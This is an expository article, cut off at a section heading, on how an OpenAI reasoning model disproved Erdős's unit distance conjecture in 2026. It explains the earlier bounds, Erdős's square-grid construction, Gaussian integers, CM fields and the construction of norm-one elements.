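# The 2026 AI Disproof of Erdős's Unit Distance Conjecture

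## The unit distance problem and the announcement of May 2026

The unit distance problem is the question of how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. It belongs to combinatorial geometry, the part of mathematics that counts arrangements of points, lines and circles. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős raised it in 1946 and conjectured that the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than n. For almost eighty years nobody could prove or refute the conjecture. On 20 May 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had refuted it.

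The problem was famous among specialists. In a 2005 collection of research problems that OpenAI (2026) quoted in its announcement, Peter Brass, William Moser and János Pach called it "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry".

### The question and its small cases

For a finite set P of points in the plane, ν(P) is the number of unit distance pairs in P, meaning unordered pairs of points exactly distance 1 apart. The problem concerns ν(n), the largest value of ν(P) among all sets of n points. The choice of length 1 does not matter, because rescaling the set turns any other fixed distance into 1. Two points are called neighbours if they form a unit distance pair. Each pair gives both of its points a neighbour, so a set of n points with M unit distance pairs has an average of 2M/n neighbours per point.

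Placing n points one unit apart along a line gives n − 1 pairs at unit distance. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* used the example of nine dots in a row, which have eight such pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 gives more. Each point has one neighbour to its right and one above it, except along the right and top edges, so the grid has about 2n pairs. A three-by-three grid has exactly 12.

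Nine points can do better still. For small n the exact maxima are known, and Alexeev, Mixon and Parshall (2024), in *The Erdős unit distance problem for small point sets*, listed them up to n = 21:

| n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν(n) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 57 |

Three points can form an equilateral triangle with side 1, so all three pairs are distance 1 apart. Four points in the plane cannot all be distance 1 from one another, so the maximum is five pairs, which two such triangles sharing a side achieve. For seven points, the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with side 1 give the maximum. Nine points can be arranged by placing a copy of one equilateral triangle with side 1 at each corner of another, slightly turned. Each point is then distance 1 from two points in its own copy and two in the other copies,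 which gives 9 × 4 / 2 = 18 pairs.

Progress on this table has been slow. Carsten Schade settled the values up to n = 14, and Péter Ágoston and Dömötör Pálvölgyi added n = 15. Alexeev and colleagues reached n = 21 by computer. They discarded every network of points and links that contains one of 74 small patterns impossible to draw with unit links, then tested the rest. The last case took about 1,000 hours of processor time. For 22 points the answer is 60 or 61, but they did not determine which. Small cases also reveal very little about what happens when n is very large, which is what the conjecture is about.

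### Reading the exponents

Mathematicians use an exponent to measure how fast ν(n) grows for large n. If a quantity grows like n^a, doubling n multiplies it by 2^a. With a = 1 it doubles; with a = 4/3 it grows about 2.52 times; with a = 1.014 it grows about 2.02 times. Constant factors do not affect the exponent, so the line, with n − 1 pairs, and the square grid, with about 2n, both have exponent 1. The notation O(n^(4/3)) means "at most some constant times n^(4/3)". The symbol o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows, so the exponent in n^(1+o(1)) may exceed 1 for every n but gets arbitrarily close to 1.

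The two exponents compared here with that of plain n are 1.014 and 4/3. The Princeton mathematician Sawin (2026) obtained the lower-bound exponent, 1.014, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* by sharpening OpenAI's argument. The exponent 4/3 comes from the best upper bound.

| n | n^1.014 | n^(4/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 10^16 |
| 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^30 | 10^40 |
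| 10^100 | 2.5 × 10^101 | 2.2 × 10^133 |
| 10^1000 | 10^1014 | 2.2 × 10^1333 |

These are values of the two functions, not of ν(n), but they show how little a small gain in the exponent matters at ordinary sizes. The function n^1.014 does not overtake the 2n of the plain grid until n passes roughly 3 × 10^21. The gain is important because it keeps growing, so that for large enough n, n^1.014 exceeds any fixed multiple of n.

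An excess that shrinks to zero eventually falls below any fixed positive value, though sometimes only for enormous n. Erdős's lower bound, discussed below, has an excess of the form c/log log n, where log is the natural logarithm and c is a positive constant. With c = 1 for simplicity, the excess is 0.38 at a million points and 0.18 at 10^100. It falls below 0.014 only when n has more than 10^30 digits, but it stays below that value for all larger n. The conjecture concerned only this eventual behaviour.

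### The bounds before 2026

Erdős (1946), in *On sets of distances of n points*, proved a lower and an upper bound in half a page. For the lower bound, he took a √n by √n square grid and rescaled it so that an unusually common distance, longer than the one between nearest neighbours, became 1. This gives ν(n) ≥ n^(1+c/log log n). The gain over the roughly 2n nearest-neighbour pairs comes from whole numbers that are a sum of two squares in many different ways. It is a factor larger than any fixed power of log n but smaller than any fixed power of n.

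His upper bound was n^(3/2), and it rests on a single fact about circles. The neighbours of a point p all lie on the circle of radius 1 around p, and two different circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points. So two points p and q never have more than two neighbours in common. Now count the triples that consist of a pair {p, q} and a common neighbour x. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are at most n(n − 1) triples. Seen from x, a point with d neighbours is a common neighbour of d(d − 1)/2 pairs. If d is the average number of neighbours, the triples therefore number at least n × d(d − 1)/2, since an uneven spread only raises the total. Comparing the two counts gives d(d − 1) ≤ 2(n − 1). This keeps d below roughly √(2n), and the number of unit distance pairs, nd/2, below a constant times n^(3/2). (Erdős arranged the counting a little differently.)

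Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to O(n^(4/3)) in 1984, and their exponent has not been improved since. Two points are at unit distance exactly when one lies on the unit circle centred at the other, so the problem amounts to counting incidences between n points and n unit circles, meaning cases of a point lying on a circle. For n points and n straight lines, the maximum number of incidences is known to be of order n^(4/3). Pach, Raz and Solymosi (2025), in *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity*, pointed out that all but one of the known proofs of the 1984 bound work for lines as well as circles. These proofs cannot give a smaller exponent, because a smaller exponent would be false for lines. The remaining proof also covers other families of curves for which 4/3 is the best possible exponent, so it cannot give a smaller one either.

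Pach and colleagues could lower the upper bound only by assuming an unproved conjecture about rigid frameworks, and then only by a factor of (log n)^(1/12), which is about 1.6 at n = 10^100. They noted that even this would be the first improvement of its kind in more than forty years. Just before OpenAI's announcement, the true exponent could still have been anything from 1 to 4/3.

### Two forms of the conjecture, and a prize

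Erdős believed that the grid was essentially the best arrangement, and the literature states this conjecture in two forms. In the strong form, there is a constant C such that ν(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n) for all large n, which would match the grid's lower bound up to the constant in the exponent. In the weak form, ν(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)), with no condition on how fast the o(1) term tends to zero. The strong form implies the weak one, but the weak form could hold without the strong one, for example if ν(n) grew like n^(1+1/√(log log n)).

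Sources disagree on which form of the conjecture dates from 1946. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper containing the disproof, attributes the strong form to Erdős's article of that year. The website Erdős Problems, edited by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, posed the problem in the same form. In the article itself, however, Erdős wrote only that a bound of n^(1+ε) "seems likely", which is the weak form. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch also gave the 1946 conjecture in the weak form, as O(n^(1+ε)) for every ε > 0, in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). OpenAI asked its model about the strong form, so a counterexample to that form alone would have been enough, but the model's proof refutes both.

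Erdős offered prize money for the weak form of the conjecture, the upper bound n^(1+o(1)). Bloom traced the history of the prize in the companion paper to OpenAI's result, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős first offered $300 in 1982, for a proof or a disproof. According to Erdős Problems, two of his papers between then and 1995 mentioned $250 for a proof. The $500 offer seems to have first appeared in print in 1995, again for a proof or a disproof. This wording matters because not all of his prizes treated the two alike. Bloom concluded that the AI had "unambiguously" solved a $500 Erdős problem.

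### Why mathematicians believed it

Much of the belief in the conjecture rested on the fact that, although generations of geometers knew the problem, none had found a construction with a better growth rate than the simple grid. Bloom thought that because Erdős never wavered in his belief, most of the effort had probably gone into proving the upper bound and little into looking for a counterexample. If so, the lack of a better construction was weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seemed. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the companion paper, said he had thought about the problem a little but had never thought of trying to disprove it.

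Gowers also described what had convinced him. Erdős's 1946 article contains a related problem about the smallest number of different distances that n points can determine. Since n points form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, if no single distance can occur more than ν(n) times, there must be at least n(n − 1)/(2ν(n)) different distances. The unit distance conjecture would therefore imply that n points always determine at least n^(1−o(1)) distances. In 2010 Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved this consequence by other means, with a lower bound of n/log n up to a constant factor. It was natural to expect a proof of the unit distance conjecture to follow in time. But a false conjecture can have true consequences, so Guth and Katz's theorem was compatible with either answer to the unit distance problem.

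There were also partial results for unit distances in restricted directions. *Many unit distances requires many directions* (Currier and Solymosi, 2025) cites a theorem of Ryan Schwartz, József Solymosi and Frank de Zeeuw on unit distances at rational angles, where the line through the two points makes a rational number of degrees with the horizontal. There are at most n^(1+6/√(log n)) such pairs, which is well within the conjectured bound. But for large n this is fewer than the grid achieves, so the theorem excludes most of the pairs in Erdős's own example. Currier and Solymosi showed that any sufficiently small set of directions gives only o(n^(4/3)) unit distances. This rules out some ways of reaching the upper bound but is still far from n^(1+o(1)).

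The most impressive evidence came from changing the definition of distance. A norm is a rule that assigns a length to every vector, and its unit ball is the set of vectors of length at most 1. In the plane, the unit ball of the ordinary Euclidean norm is a round disc. The unit ball of another norm can be any bounded convex region that is symmetric about the origin and contains the origin in its interior. The unit distance problem can be posed for any norm. In 2011 Jiří Matoušek proved that for most norms on the plane, n points have at most O(n log n log log n) unit distances. In *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms* (2023), Alon, Bucić and Sauermann removed the log log n factor by proving that the number is at most n log₂ n for most norms. They also proved a version for every higher dimension.

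In these theorems, a property holds for "most" norms if the exceptions all lie in a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set of norms is nowhere dense if every region in the space of norms, however small, has a smaller region with no members of the set. Two norms are close in this space when their unit balls nearly coincide.

No norm can have a maximum much smaller than the bound n log₂ n, either. If k vectors of length 1 are chosen at random, the sums of all possible selections from them give n = 2^k points. Each point has k neighbours at distance 1, one for every vector that can be added or removed, so there are ½ n log₂ n pairs. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann showed that getting many more pairs requires many vectors of length 1 that are combinations of a few others with rational coefficients, and most norms have few such vectors.

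OpenAI's paper presents these theorems as evidence for the conjecture, and people took them that way. But the theorems concern typical norms, and the Euclidean norm was already known to be an exception, because Erdős's grid has more than n log₂ n unit distances once n is large. The theorems could not show how exceptional it is. Not all the results on norms pointed the same way, either. Pavel Valtr had constructed a norm whose unit ball, like the disc, has no straight edges, and for which some sets of n points have on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances. Any proof of Erdős's conjecture would therefore have had to use a property specific to the round circle. The disproof also relies on such a property, the arithmetic of numbers of absolute value 1.

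### What OpenAI announced

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI published the disproof, an abridged version of the model's written reasoning, and the companion paper, in which nine outside mathematicians explained and simplified the argument. OpenAI credited the proof to an internal "general-purpose reasoning model", a language model trained to work through questions of any kind at length in writing before it answers. It said the model had not been trained specifically for mathematics, equipped to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem in particular. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. OpenAI called the result the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics.

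The theorem is that there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that ν(n) ≥ n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n. Because the same δ works for all of these n, the theorem refutes both forms of the conjecture. The strong form fails because, for any constant C, C/log log n eventually drops below δ, and every later n in the sequence violates the proposed bound. The weak form fails for the same reason, since an o(1) term in the exponent must also drop below δ. Infinitely many n are enough because both forms were claims about all large n.

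Points in the theorem's sets have at least 2n^δ neighbours on average, so the average grows like a power of n, which Erdős had thought impossible. OpenAI's paper proves that δ exists but does not calculate its value. Sawin's paper, dated the same day, gave the figure in the table above of more than n^1.014 unit distance pairs for arbitrarily large n.

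## Erdős's square grid and the arithmetic behind it

Erdős's lower bound of n^(1+c/log log n) comes from choosing a distance that occurs many times in a square grid. Let the n points form an s × s grid with integer coordinates, so that n = s². Two points are √m apart exactly when the vector (a, b) from one to the other satisfies a² + b² = m. Let r₂(m) be the number of integer vectors that satisfy this equation, counting different signs and orders separately.

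A vector (a, b) fits into the grid in (s − |a|)(s − |b|) positions, which is close to n when the grid is much wider than √m. Each pair of points gives two vectors, one in each direction, so a large grid has nearly r₂(m)/2 × n pairs at distance √m. Dividing all coordinates by √m puts these pairs at distance 1.

Nearest neighbours have m = 1 and four vectors, which give the plain grid its 2n pairs. Choosing m = 65 gives more pairs on a large grid, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Changing signs and swapping coordinates gives eight vectors from each, 16 in all, and so nearly 8n pairs. The exact count on an s × s grid is 8s² − 80s + 144. A 10 × 10 grid has only 144 such pairs, fewer than its 180 pairs of nearest neighbours, because vectors this long fit in few positions. A 100 × 100 grid has 72,144, or 7.2 for each point.

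The next step up is 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, which equals 33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12² and 24² + 23². Its 32 vectors give nearly 16n pairs. But √1105 is about 33, a long distance in a small grid, so it occurs more often than √65 only once the side of the grid reaches 64.

| m | Prime factors | √m | r₂(m) | Pairs in a very large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 8 | 4n |
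| 65 | 5, 13 | 8.1 | 16 | 8n |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 33.2 | 32 | 16n |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 179 | 64 | 32n |
| 1,185,665 | 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 | 1,089 | 128 | 64n |

All the primes in the table leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. If m is a product of t different such primes, then r₂(m) = 4 × 2^t, so each additional prime doubles the number of vectors.

### From doubling to Erdős's exponent

The size of the grid limits how many primes can be used. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, a short note on Bill Gasarch's university web pages, requires m to be at most n/100. No coordinate of a vector then exceeds a tenth of the grid's side, so each vector fits in at least 0.81n positions. The grid therefore has at least 1.62 × 2^t × n pairs of points at distance √m.

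The product of the first t primes of the form 4k + 1 has a logarithm of about t log t, so the product stays below n/100 as long as t is no more than about log n/log log n. With t of that size, 2^t is about n^(log 2/log log n), and the bound follows. The constant c can be any number below log 2, about 0.69. If n is not a perfect square, the leftover points can go anywhere, since adding points never removes a pair.

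Erdős gave all this in one sentence of his 1946 article, citing "well known theorems" on the number of solutions of u² + v² = m. He added in a footnote that the proof would use the prime number theorem for primes of the form 4k + 1, or a weaker result about how common such primes are.

The log log n comes from a shortage of small primes. A new prime p doubles the number of vectors, but it also multiplies m by p, so the grid needs p times as many points. If Erdős could have kept using new primes below some fixed size T, each doubling would have multiplied the number of points by at most T. The gain would then have been n^(log 2/log T), a fixed power of n, and the construction would have refuted his own conjecture. But only finitely many primes lie below T. Repeating a prime helps much less, because m = 5^t gives only 4(t + 1) vectors. For example, 5^8 = 390,625 gives 36, while the much smaller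 32,045 gives 64. The construction therefore has to use larger and larger primes, and the largest ones needed for n points have a logarithm of about log log n.

### The same count in the Gaussian integers

The doubling is easier to explain if the grid point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi. When a and b are integers, these numbers are called Gaussian integers. The squared length of the vector (a, b) is a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi), which is the norm of a + bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying a Gaussian integer of norm 5 by one of norm 13 gives a vector of squared length 65.

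In the Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime. It factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). To get norm 65, choose one factor of 5 and one factor of 13:

- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i
- (2 − i)(3 + 2i) = 8 + i
- (2 − i)(3 − 2i) = 4 − 7i

Multiplying each product by 1, i, −1 and −i gives the 16 vectors. The Gaussian integers have unique factorization, so different choices give different vectors, and there are no others. The prime 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i) adds another choice between two factors, so 1105 has 32 vectors.

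Primes of the form 4k + 3, such as 3 and 7, remain prime in the Gaussian integers, so they offer no choice of factors. The prime 2 factors as (1 + i)(1 − i), but it offers no real choice either, because 1 − i is −i times 1 + i.

The primes of the form 4k + 1 are the odd primes modulo which −1 has a square root. Modulo 5 the root is 2, since 2² = 4 leaves the same remainder as −1. The squared distance x² + y² therefore has the same remainder as (x + 2y)(x − 2y), and is a multiple of 5 whenever either factor is. Of the 25 possible pairs of remainders for x and y, nine make x² + y² a multiple of 5, so in a large grid about 36% of squared distances are multiples of 5, compared with 20% of whole numbers. Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026) explained in *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* that for a larger prime p of this kind the share is close to 2/p instead of 1/p. Squared distances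 in the grid therefore concentrate on numbers with many such prime factors.

### Some vocabulary for larger fields

A *number field* consists of the rational numbers, a root of a polynomial, and everything that addition, subtraction, multiplication and division produce from them. Adding i gives Q(i), the numbers a + bi with a and b rational. Its *degree*, the number of rational coordinates needed to describe an element, is 2. Adding √3 as well gives Q(i, √3), whose elements a + bi + c√3 + di√3 need four coordinates, so its degree is 4.

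The *ring of integers* of a number field consists of the elements that solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In Q(i) these are the Gaussian integers. The number (3 + 4i)/5 is in Q(i) but not in the ring, because the simplest equation it solves is 5x² − 6x + 5 = 0, and dividing by 5 to make the leading coefficient 1 leaves fractions.

An *embedding* is a way of mapping the field into the complex numbers that preserves addition and multiplication, and a field has as many embeddings as its degree. Q(i) has two, one sending i to i and the other sending i to −i. The norm of an element is the product of its images under all embeddings, which for a + bi is again (a + bi)(a − bi). Both embeddings of Q(√3) map it into the real numbers, so it is a *totally real field*. The disproof enlarges a totally real field L of degree f to K = L(i), which is an example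 of a *CM field*. OpenAI described the construction as a high-dimensional version of the square grid's arithmetic, with K in place of Q(i).

The Gaussian integers have unique factorization, but the rings of integers of some other fields do not. In Q(√−5), 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks up further. Factoring *ideals* instead of numbers restores uniqueness. An ideal is a set of elements of the field's ring of integers that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring, such as the set of all multiples of 2 + i in the Gaussian integers. Every nonzero ideal is a product of *prime ideals* in only one way. The norm of a nonzero ideal is the number of different remainders modulo the ideal, which is 5 for the multiples of 2 + i. In Q(i) every ideal consists of the multiples of a single number, so ideals add nothing new.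 Some other fields lack this property, and the class group measures how far they are from having it.

An ordinary prime *splits completely* in a field if it factors into as many different prime ideals as the field's degree allows. In Q(i), 5 splits into two. In Q(i, √3), 13 splits into four, because both −1 and 3 have square roots modulo 13. Complex conjugation groups these four ideals into two pairs, which gives two independent choices instead of one. As a result, 13 can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways. The equation x² + y² = 13 has 8 solutions in integers, all from 3² + 2². It has 16 if x and y can be any numbers of the form a + b√3 with a and b integers, because 13 is also (2√3)² + 1².

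### Why a larger fixed field gives no gain

If p splits completely in K = L(i), it gives f conjugate pairs of prime ideals and hence 2^f choices, compared with two in the Gaussian integers. Raising the degree therefore seems as if it should produce more unit distances, but it also enlarges the set of points.

In Q(i, √3), a disc contains infinitely many elements of the ring. For example, the powers of 2 − √3 are 0.268, 0.072, 0.019 and so on, approaching zero. Replacing √3 by −√3 turns them into powers of 2 + √3, which become very large. A finite set therefore requires a bound on the absolute value in every embedding. Up to conjugation, K has f complex embeddings, each contributing a disc. For a fixed field, enlarging the discs to fit vectors of length √p multiplies the number of points by about p^f, compared with p for the Gaussian grid.

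So the number of choices grows from 2 to 2^f, and the factor needed to get them grows from p to p^f. The exponent depends on the ratio of their logarithms, f log 2/(f log p), which equals log 2/log p because the degree f cancels.

Will Sawin worked this out more carefully in his contribution to the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. He wrote that the natural generalization of Erdős's grid is to fix a CM field K and take all elements of its ring of integers up to a radius that tends to infinity. To get the most choices for a given number of points, one uses the prime ideals of L with norm below some bound X that split into two in K. By the prime number theorem for prime ideals, every number field has about X/log X prime ideals of norm below X, whatever its degree. About half of those in L split in K, which gives about X/(2 log X) doublings. The product of their norms, which determines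 the number of points, has logarithm about X/2. So log X is about log log n, and the gain is again n^(log 2/log log n).

The finer terms do not favour any particular field either. For large X the largest corrections come from the zeros of the Dedekind zeta function of K, which describe how irregularly the prime ideals of K are spread. These corrections are of size √X, larger than the correction from the class group, and they oscillate, so one field is slightly better for some X and slightly worse for others. A mathematician who tried the first few fields would have seen no improvement and no reason to try a sequence of them. Sawin thought this had probably made the disproof harder to find.

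Sawin's calculation concerns one way of choosing the points, but a theorem supports its discouraging result for fixed fields. Alon and colleagues noted that, for any fixed totally real field, the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares of integers of the field grows more slowly than any positive power of the whole number D. OpenAI's model had met the same obstacle. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* includes the remark "Degree has not helped yet" after a calculation with products of small primes in a larger field gives only Erdős's rate of growth.

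### Fixing the primes and raising the degree

The solution is to fix the radius and a set of t ordinary primes, and let the degree of the field tend to infinity instead. If all t primes split completely in every field of the sequence, they supply tf conjugate pairs and 2^(tf) choices. The growing degree now supplies the small prime ideals, which removes the shortage that produced the log log n. With a fixed radius, the number of points is at most exponential in f, so a surplus of choices that is also exponential in f amounts to a fixed power of n.

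Arul Shankar, another contributor to the companion paper, described two changes of perspective in the new proof. The first is that it fixes the primes and varies the field, whereas Erdős fixed the field and allowed more and more primes. Shankar considered this change familiar in parts of number theory, where people fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits. The second is that the fields form a class field tower, a chain in which each field contains the one before, so their degrees differ. He wrote that this is much less common, particularly in problems where the dimension is fixed, as it is in the plane.

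Cosmin Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, called the use of more primes horizontal amplification and the use of higher degree vertical amplification. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, described a construction that combines the two, which people found with the help of the AI model Mythos after OpenAI's construction. It adjoins i and the square roots of many primes to the rational numbers. Each new square root doubles the degree, so the degree soon far exceeds the number of split primes t. The exponent is still about 1 plus a constant over log t, but log t is now only about log log log n. The resulting bound, n^(1+c/log log log n), refutes the strong form of Erdős's conjecture but not the weak one.

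Comparing 2^f with p^f leaves out the penalties for raising the degree. For the single prime 5, the comparison would give an exponent of 1 + log 2/log 5, or about 1.43, which the upper bound of 4/3 rules out. The model's reasoning includes a more extreme case with the prime 2, for which the same arithmetic predicts on the order of n² unit distances. The model concluded that the sizes of the numbers involved must impose a large penalty that this arithmetic omits.

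Two effects reduce this gain. Some choices of prime ideals do not correspond to any single number, and the ring of integers can become a very sparse lattice, leaving few points inside a given radius. In a fixed field, both effects are constant factors that stop mattering as n grows. In a sequence of fields, these factors can grow exponentially in f or faster and cancel the whole gain. The construction therefore needs fields in which both factors stay below C^f for some constant C, with enough split primes that 2^t exceeds C.

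## Producing many numbers of absolute value one

If a complex number u has absolute value 1, then the points z and z + u are exactly distance 1 apart for every z. The disproof needs a very large number of such u in the field K = L(i), all with a common denominator, so that adding any of them to a point of a lattice gives another point of the lattice. Proposition 2.2 of OpenAI's paper constructs these numbers from prime ideals, and most of the work is in handling ideals that are not generated by a single number.

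### Ratios of conjugate primes

In the Gaussian integers the method is a single division. The two factors of 5, 2 + i and 2 − i, both have absolute value √5, so their quotient has absolute value 1:

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

This corresponds to the right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, shrunk so that its longest side is 1. In the same way, the prime 13 gives (3 + 2i)/(3 − 2i) = (5 + 12i)/13. Products of such quotients also have absolute value 1.

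In Q(√−5), the prime 3 splits into two conjugate prime ideals, P and P̄. P consists of the numbers x + y√−5 for which x + y is a multiple of 3, and P̄ of those for which x − y is. If P were the set of multiples of a single number, that number would have norm x² + 5y² = 3, which has no solution in whole numbers. So P has no counterpart to 2 + i, and there seems to be no number to divide by its conjugate.

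The quotient P/P̄ still exists. The ideal P² consists of the multiples of 2 + √−5, and P·P̄ consists of the multiples of 3. Since P/P̄ equals P²/(P·P̄), it consists of the multiples of (2 + √−5)/3. This number has absolute value √(4 + 5)/3 = 1.

Ideal classes describe when this works. An ideal is *principal* if it consists of the multiples of one number. Two ideals belong to the same *ideal class* if their ratio is principal, meaning that multiplying one by a number of the field gives the other. The principal ideals form one class, and the *class number* h(K) is the number of classes, which is always finite. Pierce (2022) explains in *Counting problems* that h(K) equals 1 exactly when the ring of integers has unique factorization. Q(√−5) has class number 2, and P and P̄ both lie in the nonprincipal class, so their ratio is principal although neither ideal is.

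With more classes, some ratios of ideals are not generated by a single number. Q(√−23) has class number 3, and both 2 and 3 split in it. Choosing one ideal above 2 and one above 3 gives four products. Two are principal, consisting of the multiples of (1 + √−23)/2 and of (1 − √−23)/2. Dividing the first of these numbers by the second gives (−11 + √−23)/12, which again has absolute value 1. Each of the other two products is the only one in its class, so it cannot be paired with another to give such a number.

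By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds more than one. So with four products and three classes, at least two products must share a class, and there is no need to know in advance which ones.

### Why the field must be a CM field

The construction uses only one embedding of K to place the final points in the plane, but it needs u to have absolute value 1 in every embedding. The points must stay within a bound in all of them, so a step of length 1 in the plane would leave the set if it were very long in another embedding.

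If an element of a CM field has absolute value 1 in one complex embedding, it has absolute value 1 in all of them. A CM field is a quadratic extension of a totally real field, and it has no embedding into the real numbers. If L is totally real, then K = L(i) is a CM field, since no real number has square −1. Let c be the map on K that fixes every element of L and sends i to −i. In every embedding σ, c acts as complex conjugation, so |σ(u)|² = σ(u·c(u)) for every u in K. If |σ(u)| = 1 for one σ, then σ(u·c(u)) = 1. An embedding sends only 1 to 1, so u·c(u) = 1, and therefore |σ(u)| = 1 for every σ. Such a u is called a *norm-one element*.

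Outside CM fields, a number can have absolute value 1 in one embedding but not in another. Take a solution u of u + 1/u = 1 − √2, which has absolute value 1. Replacing √2 by −√2 changes the equation to u + 1/u = 1 + √2, whose solutions are about 1.88 and 0.53. The powers of u all have absolute value 1 in the first embedding and have no denominators, so they give infinitely many unit steps. But in one of the other embeddings, their absolute values are about 1.88, 3.55, 6.68 and so on.

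Alon and colleagues pointed out that this follows in general from Dirichlet's theorem on units. If a field contains non-real numbers and is closed under complex conjugation, but is not a CM field, it has infinitely many such elements, and counting them is useless without separate bounds on their size in the other embeddings. The AI company Anthropic has published a different proof that needs such bounds, because its fields have at least one real embedding and so are not CM fields. The equation u² + v² = 1 has infinitely many solutions in integers of these fields, and a theorem of van der Corput guarantees that enough of them stay within fixed size limits in every embedding.

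### The construction in a field of degree f

OpenAI's proposition starts with a totally real field L of degree f and t different primes, each of which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and splits completely in L. Let Q be their product. Because −1 has a square root modulo each of these primes, they also split completely in K = L(i) and supply tf conjugate pairs of prime ideals. The construction then has four steps:

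1. Choose one ideal from each pair and multiply the chosen ideals. There are 2^(tf) possible products.
2. Sort the products by ideal class. Since there are h(K) classes, the fullest one contains at least 2^(tf)/h(K) products.
3. Fix one product B in that class. For each product A in the class, the ratio A/B consists of the multiples of a single number α.
4. Set u = α/ᾱ, where ᾱ = c(α).

Numerator and denominator have equal absolute values in every embedding, so |u| = 1 in all of them.

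In general, α has absolute value 1 only up to a unit (an integer of the field whose inverse is also an integer), so the last step is needed even though α already had absolute value 1 in the examples above. Every product A satisfies A·Ā = (Q), the ideal of all multiples of Q, and so does B. Therefore α·ᾱ is a unit of L. If L is the field of rational numbers, the only positive unit is 1, but larger fields have others. In Q(i, √3), for instance, (1 + √3)/(1 + i) is a unit of absolute value 1.93 in one embedding and 0.52 in another. Dividing it by its conjugate gives −i, which has absolute value 1 in every embedding.

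No two products give the same u. If A and B contain different members of a conjugate pair, one member appears squared in the numerator of u and the other squared in the denominator; if they contain the same member, the pair cancels. The factorization of u therefore determines A. No ideal occurs in the denominator to a power higher than the second, so Q²u is always an integer of K. The common denominator Q² depends on the chosen primes but not on f, so it stays the same as the degree grows.

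The smallest case is L = Q with the single prime 5. If B is the set of multiples of 2 − i, the two choices give u = 1 and u = (−7 + 24i)/25, which is the square of (3 + 4i)/5.

These numbers also give sums of two squares, as in Erdős's grid. Let D = Q² and w = Du, so that w·w̄ = D². Then x = w + w̄ and y = (w − w̄)/i are integers of L, and x² + y² = 4D². For example, w = −7 + 24i gives 14² + 48² = 2500. Alon and colleagues observed that, in a suitable sequence of fields, D can stay fixed while the number of ways to write 4D² as such a sum grows exponentially with the degree of the field.

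### The quantity γ

Suppose that h(K) ≤ H^f for some constant H, as is the case for OpenAI's fields. The construction then yields at least 2^(tf)/H^f numbers of absolute value 1. This equals e^(γf), where

γ = t log 2 − log H.

Raising the degree by one multiplies the guaranteed count of these numbers by 2^t/H. For example, with the invented values t = 10 and H = 500, the factor is 1024/500, or about 2.05, and a field of degree 100 has more than 10^31 such numbers. With H = 2,000, the factor is about 0.51, and the guaranteed count soon drops below one. The proposition is then useless, because u = 1, which comes from choosing A = B, already meets the guarantee.

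The disproof depends on γ being positive, because no later part of the proof adds more unit steps. OpenAI's exponent gain δ is γ divided by a number that does not change as f grows. Turning the steps into a planar set loses another factor for each degree, but that factor can be made as close to 1 as necessary, so any positive γ is enough.

The pigeonhole step works even if the class number grows exponentially with the degree, provided that the fields and primes are chosen so that 2^t grows faster than H. Using only fields with class number 1 would be simpler and would avoid the loss altogether, but according to Pierce, nobody knows whether infinitely many number fields have class number 1, or even whether infinitely many have class numbers below some common bound.

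In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Tao did the sorting without ideal classes. He replaced the equation w·w̄ = m with the weaker condition that w·w̄ is a multiple of m. Each choice of factors of m then defines a lattice of possible values of w. By a theorem of Minkowski, each lattice contains a fairly short nonzero w, so w·w̄ = am for some a in a limited range. Keeping the w's with the most common value of a gives many numbers of the same length. Tao considered this more elementary than the argument with ideals but largely equivalent to it.

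Sawin refined the sorting to lose less, grouping the products so that all the numbers β obtained from one group have the same value of β·β̄. A single rescaling then turns them all into unit steps, so there is no need to divide by the conjugate, which squares the denominators. There are at most 2^(f+1)·h(K)/h(L) groups, so the class number of L reduces the loss. He also allowed the lattice to be any ideal of K, not just the ring of integers.

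### One prime used many times

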